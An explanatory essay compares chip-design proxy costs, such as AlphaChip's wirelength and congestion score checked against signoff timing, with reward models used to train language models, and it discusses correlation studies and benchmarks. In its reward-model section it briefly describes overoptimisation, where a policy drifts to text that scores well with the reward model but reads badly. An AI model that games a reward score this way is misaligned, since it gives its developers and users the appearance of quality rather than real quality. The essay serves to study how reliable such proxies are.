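# Fast Proxies and Signoff in Chip Design: Lessons for Checking Reward Models

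## Fast scores and costly verdicts in chips and in language models

In chip design, signoff is the last and most accurate set of analyses that a layout must pass before the design team sends it to a factory. Signoff is too slow to run on every candidate layout that the software compares when it arranges a chip's parts. The software therefore minimises a proxy, a quickly computed score that stands in for the quality the team cares about, and the team finds out much later whether a better score meant a better chip. Developers of language models use a reward model in a similar way. It is a neural network that gives an answer a numerical score almost at once, standing in for a person's careful judgement, which takes minutes or hours and costs money.

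In both fields, the slower, more resource-intensive judgement is the verdict. Over decades, chip designers have developed ways to manage differences between score and verdict, including correlation studies, staged checks, recalibration and safety margins. These methods may or may not suit reward models.

### From netlist to finished chip

Physical design starts from a netlist, which lists a circuit's components and the electrical connections between them, called nets. Engineers describe the circuit in a language that resembles program code, and logic synthesis turns that description into the netlist. Most components are standard cells, which are small logic gates and storage elements. The rest are macros, which are large ready-made parts such as memories. A single block of a Google AI chip holds millions of standard cells and up to a few hundred macros (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues,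 2021, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*).

Placement gives every component a position. Macros usually go first, because they take up so much of the surface that everything else has to fit around them, and the standard cells follow. Macro placement can be quick. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial macro placer from the software company Cadence took between about two minutes and two hours on each of nine test cases.

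The next step builds the clock tree, a branching network that carries the clock signal to all storage elements at nearly the same time. Routing follows in two passes. Global routing divides the chip into coarse regions and plans which regions each wire will cross. Detailed routing then sets each wire's exact path and metal layer, following the factory's rules on width and spacing.

Once the wires exist, a step called extraction computes their resistance and capacitance, which determine how long a signal takes to travel. These values depend on choices that placement leaves open, such as which metal layer a wire uses. LibreLane's *Achieving Timing Closure*, a guide to an open-source design flow, gives the resistance of a micrometre of wire in a 130-nanometre process as 0.893 ohms on the first metal layer and 0.018 ohms on the fifth. Two wires of the same length can therefore differ about fiftyfold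 in resistance.

Static timing analysis then adds up the delays along the paths between storage elements and compares each total with the clock. It assumes the worst case, in which every gate switches. The LibreLane flow runs this analysis before placement, at several later points, and finally on the extracted values. For signoff, engineers repeat it at many corners, each a combination of manufacturing variation, voltage, temperature and operating mode. Kahng's *New Directions for Learning-Based IC Design Tools and Methodologies* puts the number of corners for advanced chips at more than 200. Signoff also includes checks that the geometry obeys the factory's rules and that the layout matches the intended circuit. In the flow chart in Lienig's textbook slides, *Timing Closure*, a design that fails timing at this point goes back for local repairs to placement and routing.

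Manufacturing is slower still. An advanced process can have 600 to 1,000 steps or more, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives an example in which wafers spend three months in the factory.

In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) timed the steps from placement to detailed routing on ten open-source circuits of 33,000 to 427,000 cells and averaged the time for each step.

| Measurement of one placement | Average time to obtain it |
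|---|---|
| Wire-length estimate from positions alone | under 0.01 hours |
| Timing estimate before the clock tree | 0.08 hours |
| Timing after the clock tree | 0.14 hours |
| Timing after global routing | 0.20 hours |
| Timing after detailed routing | 3.7 hours |

Detailed routing accounts for about 95 per cent of the total time. Industrial blocks take much longer. Mirhoseini and colleagues describe engineers waiting up to 72 hours for commercial tools to evaluate one placement, and Kahng writes that a single pass through the whole flow can easily take two weeks for a block of ten million components.

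Published studies rarely go as far as full signoff, and they stop at different stages of the design flow. Chen and Han treat the numbers after detailed routing as the truth. Cheng and colleagues go one step further, to the repairs that follow routing. They note that the chip results in Google's 2021 paper were measured after only global routing. "Verdict" can therefore refer to results from different stages, and a proxy that agrees with an earlier verdict may still disagree with a later one.

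### Wirelength and slack

The usual quick estimate of wire length is half-perimeter wirelength, or HPWL. For each net, take the smallest rectangle that contains all its end points and add the rectangle's width to its height:

HPWL(net) = (x_max − x_min) + (y_max − y_min)

A layout's half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) is the sum of the HPWLs of its nets. For a net with two or three end points, HPWL equals the length of the shortest horizontal and vertical wiring that connects them. For larger nets, it is a lower bound on that length.

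Timing has its own measure. Slack is the time by which a signal beats its deadline:

slack = required arrival time − actual arrival time

Negative slack is a violation. A chip has a great many end points at which signals must arrive on time, and engineers summarise them with two numbers:

WNS = the smallest slack at any end point

TNS = the sum of the slacks at all end points where slack is negative

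WNS stands for worst negative slack and TNS for total negative slack. AMD's *Setup Area (Max Delay Analysis)* (2022), from a manual for chip designers, notes that WNS can be positive despite its name. TNS adds up only the worst violation at each end point and is zero when every signal is on time.

An example with invented numbers shows how these quantities are related. A storage element at position (0, 0) sends a signal to a gate at (30, 40), which passes it to a second storage element at (90, 90), all in micrometres. The first net has an HPWL of 30 + 40 = 70 and the second of 60 + 50 = 110, so the layout's HPWL is 180. Suppose each micrometre of wire adds one picosecond of delay, the first storage element takes 100 picoseconds to release the signal, and the gate takes 150. The signal then arrives after 100 + 70 + 150 + 110 = 430 picoseconds. If the clock ticks every 500 picoseconds and the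 second storage element needs a steady input for the last 50, the deadline is 450 picoseconds and the slack is +20.

Suppose the detailed router finds a macro in the way and takes the second wire around it, which lengthens the wire from 110 to 150. The signal now arrives at 470. Slack falls to −20, and because there is only one path, WNS and TNS are both −20. The HPWL is still 180, because no component has moved. If a second end point missed its deadline by 30, WNS would be −30 and TNS would be −50.

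This check catches signals that arrive too late, and a companion check catches those that arrive too early. A slower clock does not fix early arrivals, and according to LibreLane, they can leave a chip completely non-functional.

### AlphaChip's proxy cost

AlphaChip is Google's method for placing macros with reinforcement learning. A neural network places the macros on a grid one at a time. The standard cells are grouped into a few thousand clusters to save time, and a simpler procedure then arranges these clusters by treating connections as springs. The network receives a reward only at the end, equal to the negative of a proxy cost. Over many rounds, training shifts the network towards placements with a lower proxy cost.

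A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from the published paper and code. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the cost as:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength here is the average HPWL per net, divided by the width plus the height of the chip area. Density is the average crowding of the fullest 10 per cent of grid cells. To measure congestion, the program routes each net along a simple path, adds up the share of each grid cell's wiring capacity that the nets and macros would use, and averages the highest 5 per cent of the values. Lower values are better for all three measures.

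Google's 2021 paper sets the weights for congestion and density to 0.01. The code that Google released later uses 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, and Google engineers advised the San Diego group to use 0.5 for both. The choice can change which measure contributes most to the total. For the processor core Ariane, which has 133 macros, one AlphaChip layout in the updated assessment scored 0.102 on wirelength, 0.518 on density and 0.973 on congestion. With both weights at 0.5, the total is 0.848, of which congestion makes up 57 per cent and wirelength 12 per cent. With both at 0.01, wirelength would make up 87 per cent of the total.

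No term in the formula measures timing or power. Mirhoseini and colleagues justify this by saying that wirelength correlates with both. They also say that an approximate reward has to be positively correlated with the "true reward", meaning the output of a commercial design tool. Whether the proxy cost meets that condition has to be measured.

They could not train on the true reward because training needs too many evaluations. It takes tens of thousands of examples according to the 2021 paper, and hundreds of thousands according to an earlier preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020). According to both, the reward needs to be computed in a few milliseconds. In the settings given in the updated assessment, a recent version of the code builds 256 complete placements per training iteration, and Google suggests 200 iterations, which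 gives a rough count of 51,200 placements. Detailed routing for all of them would take about 22 years of machine time at 3.7 hours each, the average on Chen and Han's modest circuits, and about 420 years at 72 hours each.

With 256 machines running in parallel, the 22 years become a month and the 420 years become 20 months. But that covers only one training run for one block, and a chip has dozens of blocks. The obstacle is therefore expense, and a team may well be able to afford fifty verdicts even if it cannot afford 51,200.

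Other optimisers need more evaluations. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeping the improvements and some of the changes that make it worse, though fewer of these as the run goes on. The annealer in the updated assessment runs 80 copies in parallel, and on Ariane each copy tries about 48 million changes in roughly 11 hours, or more than a thousand per second. At the other extreme, a human designer who tries a new layout every few days can wait for the verdict each time.

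Incomplete test circuits are an obstacle for researchers, as well as time. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found that popular test circuits often lacked the files that later steps need. Some had no definitions for the amplifiers in the clock tree, and others had incomplete descriptions of the metal layers. Researchers can compute little more than HPWL with such circuits.

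### Reward models

A reward model learns to score answers from human preferences rather than from a formula an engineer wrote. Developers collect prompts, show people two answers to each, and record which one they prefer. Developers often use comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score single answers consistently from day to day.

To turn choices into scores, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

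P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent.

The reward model usually begins as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the network to make people's choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). This loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, and training makes a much larger correction in the second case.

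The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. Zero slack, by contrast, marks the line between a signal that arrives in time and one that arrives late.

With the reward model in place, developers train the policy, the language model that will answer users. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation, which AlphaChip also uses. Most developers add a penalty, so that the policy maximises:

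average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on human choices about only certain kinds of answers. A policy that moves far from those answers can produce text that scores well but reads badly. This is called overoptimisation, and it can also happen with chip placers.

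Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without further training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for a high score. Chip designers choose layouts in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues take the layouts from the 80 annealing copies and send the one with the lowest proxy cost on to routing.

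Developers can do without a reward model for some tasks, such as programs that a test suite can check or proofs that a proof checker can check. Reward models matter most for advice, explanation, writing and other work where no program can distinguish a good answer from a poor one.

### Rank correlation and reward fidelity

An optimiser needs a proxy mainly to put candidates in the right order. Rank correlation measures exactly this. It runs from −1, where two scores put the same items in opposite orders, through 0, where the orders are unrelated, to 1, where they are identical. Kendall's tau compares the items two at a time:

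tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If the proxy ranks four layouts 1, 2, 3, 4 and the verdict ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, which is calculated from the differences between each layout's two ranks, is 0.8. A rho from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a tau from another. Because lower proxy cost and higher slack are better, a useful proxy cost correlates negatively with raw slack unless the analyst flips the sign of one of them.

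Researchers on reward models more often report accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the person's preferred answer higher. When there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one. A reward model with 75 per cent accuracy has a tau of 0.5, and one with 50 per cent accuracy has a tau of 0, which is no better than chance.

Reward fidelity is how well a reward model's scores agree with the human judgement they stand for, on the answers developers use it to judge. High accuracy on a test set does not guarantee high fidelity, because the test set may pair a good answer with an obviously bad one. In best-of-N, the reward model has to choose among answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, which can be nearly alike and therefore harder to rank.

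### How the two settings line up

| Chip design | Language models | A difference that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Answer | A layout is a set of positions under hard physical limits, an answer is free text |
| Placer | Policy | Many placers start afresh on each chip, a policy carries what it learned to every later prompt |
| Proxy cost | Reward-model score | Engineers write the proxy cost by hand, training fits the reward model to past verdicts |
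| Signoff or post-route result | Careful human judgement | Signoff applies fixed limits to computed quantities, people disagree with one another |

The match is a hypothesis, and it could fail at any row. The third row may favor reward models, since a score fitted to verdicts should track them better than a formula that was not fitted to anything. The last row may count against them, because a correlation study is no more reliable than the verdict it uses. A practice that works for chips belongs in reward modelling only if experiments with reward models show that it works there too.

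## Does the fast score rank chip layouts as the finished design does?

Designers run a correlation study to find out whether a proxy ranks layouts correctly. They score a set of layouts with the proxy, take each one through the full design flow, and compare the two rankings. The published studies of macro placement suggest that some common proxies track the length of the finished wires reasonably well, but there is much less evidence that they track timing. The measured correlations also depend heavily on which layouts are sampled.

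### How to run a correlation study

A team can collect layouts from repeated runs of one placer, from several placers, or from different points in one optimisation run. They should all be layouts of the same circuit, because a large circuit has more wire than a small one whatever the placer does.

Cheng and colleagues then score each layout by computing AlphaChip's proxy cost with Google's own program, even for layouts that other placers made. They fix the macros where the other placer put them and let the program arrange the clusters of standard cells, so every layout is treated the same way.

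For the final evaluation, the team loads the macro positions into Cadence's place-and-route software and discards the positions of all standard cells. The software places the standard cells again and runs the rest of the flow, up to the repairs after routing. The team then records routed wirelength, power, WNS and TNS.

The finished design is a fair test of the proxy's score only if the macros stay roughly where they were when the proxy scored them. *See it to Place it* (2026) describes a placer guided by a model that takes in both images and text. When the placer's developers let a later tool move the macros, the tool rearranged them so drastically that the final numbers had little to do with the original layout.

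### Six layouts of one processor

Cheng and colleagues give both scores for six layouts of BlackParrot, each from a different source. BlackParrot is a four-core processor with 220 macros, laid out here in NanGate45, a free 45-nanometre technology. RePlAce is an academic placer that treats components as electric charges that repel one another.

| Source of layout | Proxy cost | Rank by proxy cost | TNS (nanoseconds) | Rank by TNS |
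|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 1 | −3,012.8 | 6 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 2 | −1,486.5 | 5 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 3 | −356.2 | 2 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 4 | −1,203.4 | 4 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 5 | −868.0 | 3 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 6 | −321.9 | 1 |

Six layouts make 15 pairs. The annealed layout has the best proxy cost and the worst TNS, so all five of its pairs disagree. The pre-trained AlphaChip layout comes second on proxy cost and second to last on TNS, and its four remaining pairs disagree too. The commercial placer's layout beats AlphaChip from scratch and RePlAce on both scores, which gives two pairs that agree, but it loses to the human layout on TNS. The last three pairs all disagree. Kendall's tau is therefore:

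tau = (2 − 13) / 15 = −0.73

Anyone who had picked the layout with the lowest proxy cost would have picked the one with the worst timing.

The proxy seems to have gone wrong by penalizing the human layout heavily for crowding that did little harm. The human layout's proxy cost is 0.385 higher than the annealed layout's. All of that difference comes from the density and congestion terms, because the wirelength terms are identical at 0.054. Yet both layouts finished routing without breaking the factory's rules, and the human one ended up with 10 per cent less wire.

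Still, six points are limited evidence. If the two rankings were unrelated, a tau at least this far from zero would occur in 40 of the 720 possible orders, or about one time in eighteen. Two other groups of six in the same paper give a tau close to zero. It is +0.07 for BlackParrot in a 12-nanometre process and −0.07 for MemPool Group, a larger design with 324 macros, in the 45-nanometre technology.

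The comparison is also confounded, because each layout comes from a different placer and human designers may attend to timing in ways that the proxy cost does not measure. The sample therefore compares placers as much as it tests the proxy. It also has only one layout per placer, although TNS can vary a good deal between repeat runs.

### Thirty layouts from one placer

For a cleaner test, Cheng and colleagues collected 30 layouts of Ariane that AlphaChip produced after training from scratch, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. They used ASAP7, a free 7-nanometre technology for academic research from Arizona State University and the chip company Arm. The table gives Kendall's tau between each fast score and each final measurement. The last row comes from the group's 2023 study, which used Ariane in the 45-nanometre technology and a proxy cost cut-off of 0.9.

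| Fast score | Routed wirelength | Power | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength term | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Density term | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Congestion term | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Proxy cost | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Proxy cost, 2023 study | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Thirty layouts make 435 pairs. A tau of 0.40 means that proxy cost and routed wirelength rank about 305 of them, or 70 per cent, in the same order. For TNS the figure is about 237 pairs, or 54.5 per cent, where chance would give about 217. With only 30 layouts, two unrelated rankings would produce a tau between −0.25 and 0.25 about 19 times in 20. The results for wirelength and power fall outside that range, and the two timing results fall well inside it. But the sample is so small that a true tau of 0.3 with TNS could easily produce a measured value of 0.09.

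The researchers conclude that relying on this proxy "is not a sound physical design strategy". Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, Google researchers who worked on AlphaChip, had already responded to the 2023 version of the study in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They interpret the same numbers as a weak but positive correlation between the proxy and every final measurement except area, which their method does not try to reduce. They add that weak correlations are common in machine learning. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word, which is a noisy signal.

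Random noise in a proxy's scores averages out over many layouts. But if the proxy leaves out something that matters, such as which signal paths are close to missing their timing deadlines, its scores will be biased, and scoring more layouts will not remove the bias.

Goldie and colleagues also argue that the weights on density and congestion probably needed adjusting for the old 45-nanometre technology. But in the newer results, none of the three terms has a tau above 0.15 with either timing measure, so changing the weights alone is unlikely to help much.

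However, other data in the 2026 paper show stronger agreement between proxy cost and TNS. To see how much results vary between runs, Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same version of Ariane. Ranking those nine layouts by each measure gives 31 pairs that agree and 5 that disagree, a tau of 0.72. Ten annealing runs with different random seeds give a tau of 0.29. The 0.09 comes from a larger sample and deserves more weight, but a gap this wide suggests that it is not a fixed property of the proxy, even for one circuit.

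### Why wirelength and timing can part ways

The physical case for wirelength is simple, and *See it to Place it* sets it out. Longer wires slow signals down. They also cost power, because the power a chip uses in switching is proportional to the capacitance it has to charge:

power ∝ activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Wires supply much of that capacitance in modern chips. Cutting total wirelength should therefore help with both power and delay.

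Shorter wirelength should improve timing on average. But the wirelength term averages over all the nets in the circuit, while worst negative slack (WNS) depends on a single path and total negative slack (TNS) only on the endpoints where signals arrive late. A placer can therefore improve wirelength but worsen WNS by shortening ten thousand wires that had time to spare and lengthening one that did not. Repairs after placement change the ranking further, because the design software strengthens gates and adds buffers on late paths, and it can rescue some layouts more easily than others.

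The same paper offers the best counter-example to the pessimistic view. It compares layouts found by searching for low wirelength with layouts from five other placers, after detailed routing on four circuits. The layouts from the search had the best or joint best TNS on all four, but only one circuit is much of a test of timing. On two of the others nearly every placer had the same TNS, and on the third the six results lay within 0.2 per cent of one another. On the remaining circuit, the version of Ariane with 133 macros, ranking the placers by routed wirelength and by TNS gives a tau of +0.73. The longest layout there had about a quarter more wire than the shortest, so wirelength and timing can agree closely when some layouts are much worse than others. But this wirelength is known only after routing.

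### Testing across many circuits

Wang and colleagues built the ChiPBench benchmark to see whether the problem extends beyond a few processors. They ran six AI placers through the whole design flow on 20 circuits and found the final power, performance and area unsatisfactory. They point out that placers often overlook regularity (how neatly the macros line up) and dataflow (the route data takes between parts of the circuit). Human designers consider these qualities, but HPWL does not directly measure them.

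According to Chen and Han's summary of recent benchmarking, HPWL has almost no correlation with either WNS or TNS, and all six AI placers did worse overall than a baseline that follows the circuit's hierarchy. In their own study, they found that timing estimates made before routing also do poorly at ranking layouts by their final timing.

Most of these placers minimise macro HPWL, which counts only the connections between macros and fixed terminals. It is very fast to compute because it ignores the standard cells, but this leaves out most of the circuit. A placer can score well by packing the macros tightly together, which may leave only scattered gaps for the standard cells and force their wires to take long detours.

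Combining results from many circuits brings a statistical trap. Here are invented numbers for three circuits with three layouts each:

| Circuit | HPWL of its three layouts | Routed wirelength of the same layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10, 11, 12 | 15, 14, 13 |
| Medium | 100, 110, 120 | 150, 140, 130 |
| Large | 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 | 1,500, 1,400, 1,300 |

Within every circuit the proxy ranks the layouts in reverse order, so tau and Spearman's rho are both −1. Pooling all nine layouts gives 36 pairs. The proxy and the finished design disagree on the nine pairs from the same circuit, but they agree on the 27 pairs from different circuits because bigger circuits have more wire on both measures. The pooled tau is +0.5 and the pooled rho is +0.8, which makes the proxy look fairly good even though it would mislead a user every time they compared layouts of the same circuit.

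Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem and avoid it in *EGGPlacer*. They made four versions of their own placer by switching two kinds of guidance on or off, ran each on the 20 ChiPBench circuits with three random seeds, and averaged over the seeds to get 80 observations. For each circuit, they divided every measurement by its geometric mean across the four versions and took the logarithm, which removes differences in circuit size. They then compared three fast scores with routed wirelength.

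| Fast score | Spearman's rho with routed wirelength | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro HPWL | −0.47 | −0.69 to −0.21 | not given |
| HPWL after an outside tool placed the standard cells | 0.66 | 0.41 to 0.84 | 72.5% |
| HPWL after the routing flow's own tool placed them | 0.92 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 91.7% |

Macro HPWL ranked the versions in nearly the reverse of their finished order. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that this holds for other placers, and their comparison covers only four closely related versions. But their averages for six separate methods show a similar pattern. The placer ChipDiffusion had the lowest macro HPWL and almost the longest finished wires, while EGGPlacer had the shortest finished wires and nearly twice ChipDiffusion's macro HPWL.

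The scores in the table's two lower rows are both the ordinary HPWL of the complete circuit. Both tools spread components apart by treating them as electric charges, and both started from the same macro positions. Even so, the two scores ranked 31 of the 120 pairs differently. The flow's own HPWL identified the version with the shortest finished wires on 18 of the 20 circuits. The outside tool's HPWL identified it on 8, and picking one of the four versions at random would be right on about 5. Much of a proxy's fidelity may therefore come from using the same tools as the verdict, and a correlation that one team measures may not hold for another team with different software.

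A rho of 0.92 is about the highest any proxy reaches in these studies, but it applies to routed wirelength. Zhou and colleagues leave a fast proxy for the timing metrics WNS and TNS to future work.

### Correlation among good layouts

Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 correlation study included only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, gave no reason for the cutoff, and so excluded most of the critics' own results. The complaint is fair, because restricting a sample to layouts that score well lowers the correlation even when the proxy is unchanged.

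Height matters a great deal to basketball ability in the general population, but it is a weaker predictor of who plays best among professionals, who are nearly all tall. A proxy becomes less predictive when its range narrows and the other factors that affect quality vary as much as before.

If both scores follow normal distributions, the effect has a formula. Let ρ be the correlation across all layouts, and let u be the spread of proxy scores in the selected group divided by their spread across all layouts. The correlation within the selected group is:

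r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For the best tenth by proxy, u is 0.41. A correlation of 0.8 overall then becomes:

r = (0.8 × 0.41) / √(0.36 + 0.64 × 0.17) ≈ 0.48

Among the best half the correlation would be 0.63, and among the best hundredth 0.38. The proxy has not changed at any point.

The formula also works backwards, so it can be used to roughly correct the results for Ariane. If the cut-off of 1.0 kept the best tenth of all the layouts the method might produce, the tau of 0.40 with routed wirelength would correspond to a correlation of about 0.87 across the full range, which is strong. The tau of 0.09 with TNS would correspond to about 0.33. Both estimates rest on a guess about how selective the cut-off was, and the tau of 0.09 could be due to chance alone. Still, they suggest that the proxy may be good for wirelength across the full range of layouts, but probably isn't for timing.

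Whether to make this correction depends on how one uses the proxy. Early in a run, a placer has to tell terrible layouts from reasonable ones, so the full-range correlation is the relevant one. If that correlation is 0.8 and the placer uses the proxy to choose the best of 100 random layouts, the chosen layout's finished design will be, on average, 2.0 standard deviations better than the mean, compared with 2.5 for a perfect proxy. Choosing this way takes almost none of the computation needed to finish and evaluate all 100 designs.

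However, the placer soon moves past the terrible layouts and spends the rest of its run comparing good layouts with slightly better ones. The designer finally chooses which of a few top-scoring layouts to send on for routing. In the example above, the proxy would order about 80 per cent of random pairs correctly, but only about two thirds of pairs from the best tenth. The low correlation among good layouts is therefore an accurate measure of how well the proxy works for these later choices, not a statistical artifact.

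The cut-off in the Ariane study therefore understates how well the proxy works as a general guide, but gives a more realistic picture of how well it ranks finalists. A study that reported figures for both uses would settle much of this argument. On Ariane in ASAP7, the cut-off of 1.0 also excludes the layouts from human experts, RePlAce and the commercial placer, which score between 1.23 and 1.46. The thirty layouts therefore can't show whether the proxy is right to rank those below AlphaChip's.

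### The dispute over AlphaChip

The correlation study is part of a longer dispute over AlphaChip, Google's layout method. Google's researchers wrote in 2021 that it took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". In their independent assessment, published in 2023, Cheng and colleagues reported that simulated annealing and human experts did better than AlphaChip, and that AlphaChip's results depended on an initial placement from commercial software.

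Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics had not run the method as published. Their main complaint was the lack of pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other circuits before it is given the one it has to place. They compared this to judging a Go program that had never been trained on a game of Go. They also objected to the critics' computing power, training length and use of old technologies. The critics changed most of these things for their 2026 study. In the table below, collectors are the parallel processes that build practice layouts to train the network.

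| Condition | Google's work | Critics, 2023 | Critics, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | On 20 blocks of Google's AI chips | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 blocks |
| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | 200 suggested with the released code | 200 | 400 |
| Technology | Below 7 nanometres | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |

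The critics kept eight graphics processors because a later paper from Google recommends that set-up. They also cite the paper to argue that extra collectors make training faster but not better.

Cheng and colleagues' conclusions barely changed. Simulated annealing reached the lowest proxy cost in six of nine combinations of circuit and technology. On the two larger circuits, human experts beat pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measurements in five of six cases. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and the commercial placer fewer than three. Contrary to Google's results, pre-training did not speed up learning on Ariane, but it did let AlphaChip handle a 532-macro circuit on which training from scratch had failed.

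One of the 2023 findings did not hold up on the newer test, where the initial placement made little difference to the result. This fits what Goldie and colleagues had said.

In the nine comparisons, the commercial placer never had the lowest proxy cost, yet it produced the shortest finished wires in eight. Between annealing and pre-trained AlphaChip, the layout with the lower proxy cost had the worse TNS in most cases. Annealing may well be better at minimising the proxy cost, but that is weaker evidence of a better finished design than it seems.

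Google's strongest evidence comes from its products. Goldie and colleagues report that engineers used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of Google's AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, plus 7 in a data-centre processor. They also report that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method. In an internal blind test on 20 blocks in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. After complaints, *Nature* reviewed the 2021 paper again and published an addendum in 2024. The Google researchers say the addendum upholds their work.

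A company seems unlikely to put poor layouts into its most important chips to protect a research paper, as Goldie and her co-authors argue. But outsiders can't check the comparisons, because the blocks are secret and licences for commercial tools forbid publishing how the tools performed. Cheng and colleagues say that, as of November 2025, they knew of no published reproduction of the 2021 results by anyone outside Google. Their own circuits are open but less like Google's. To test the method as first published, they chose not to use a newer standard-cell placer that Google now recommends.

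Both sides could be right about what they measured. AlphaChip may do well on Google's blocks, with Google's settings and after pre-training on similar designs, and still lose to older methods on public circuits. Success in production also doesn't show that the proxy cost ranks layouts well. In the blind test, engineers ranked the layouts by their final measurements. A team that checks its candidates this way can produce good chips even with a mediocre proxy, because it catches the proxy's mistakes before manufacturing.

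The two sides also measured results at different stages, Google after global routing and the critics after the final repairs. Comparing layouts at the earlier stage is reasonable if little changes afterwards. But a proxy that estimates congestion on a coarse grid resembles global routing more than the finished wires, so it may look more accurate when judged at that stage. Cheng and colleagues have posted some results for both stages in their public repository, so anyone can check how much the choice of stage matters.

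## How well reward-model scores predict human judgement and trained behaviour

Researchers can use a correlation study to check how accurate a reward model is on pairs of answers, whether it ranks several answers to the same prompt correctly, and whether reward models with better test results also produce better policies.

To test whether reward-model scores predict trained behaviour, a study trains a policy with each of several reward models and compares the reward models' test scores with the quality of the policies. The sample consists of reward models, whereas a chip study's sample consists of many layouts evaluated with one proxy. Each data point requires a full policy training run, so the samples are small.

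In published studies, reward models agree with human judgements moderately well. Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well in the largest study, but they predict the results of training much less well.

### Picking the preferred answer

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models' preferences with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors read two anonymous answers to their question and pick the better one. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The votes came from 6,120 people and covered answers by 20 language models. The most accurate reward model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with the voters 66.6 per cent of the time, which is a tau of 0.33. A panel of large language models acting as judges reached 68.6 per cent. Neither can be expected to reach 100 per cent, because voters disagree with one another on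 close calls.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the model has to pick one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The best model averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3 at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

How researchers produce the bad answers partly explains such differences. For some prompts, Malik and colleagues told a language model to insert subtle errors or drift from the question. On their factual questions, reward models caught these inserted errors more easily than the mistakes language models make without being told to, which are the kind a policy makes during training.

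### Ranking answers to one prompt

For a harder test, Frick and colleagues collected 32 answers to each prompt from a single language model, using tasks with checkable solutions, and drew pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Athene-RM-70B did best again, preferring the right answer in an average of 69 per cent of pairs over five subjects. On short Python programs, however, Nemotron-4-340B scored 49 per cent and InternLM2-7B 44 per cent, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

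Pooling is misleading for the Chatbot Arena votes too. The researchers ranked the 20 language models by their average scores from Athene-RM-70B, and this ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.93 with the human ranking, although the reward model got a third of the individual pairs wrong. Many of its errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but they remain in the scores of individual answers, which an optimiser uses.

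### From test score to trained policy

Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored them all. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, then trained a copy of Llama on the pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the copy to favour the higher-scoring answers without scoring new ones during training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained copies, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

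The policies' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, so the best would be expected to win about 56 per cent of its comparisons with the worst. The untrained model was rated 1,178, so training with four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. The largest of them, Nemotron-4-340B, produced the lowest-rated policy.

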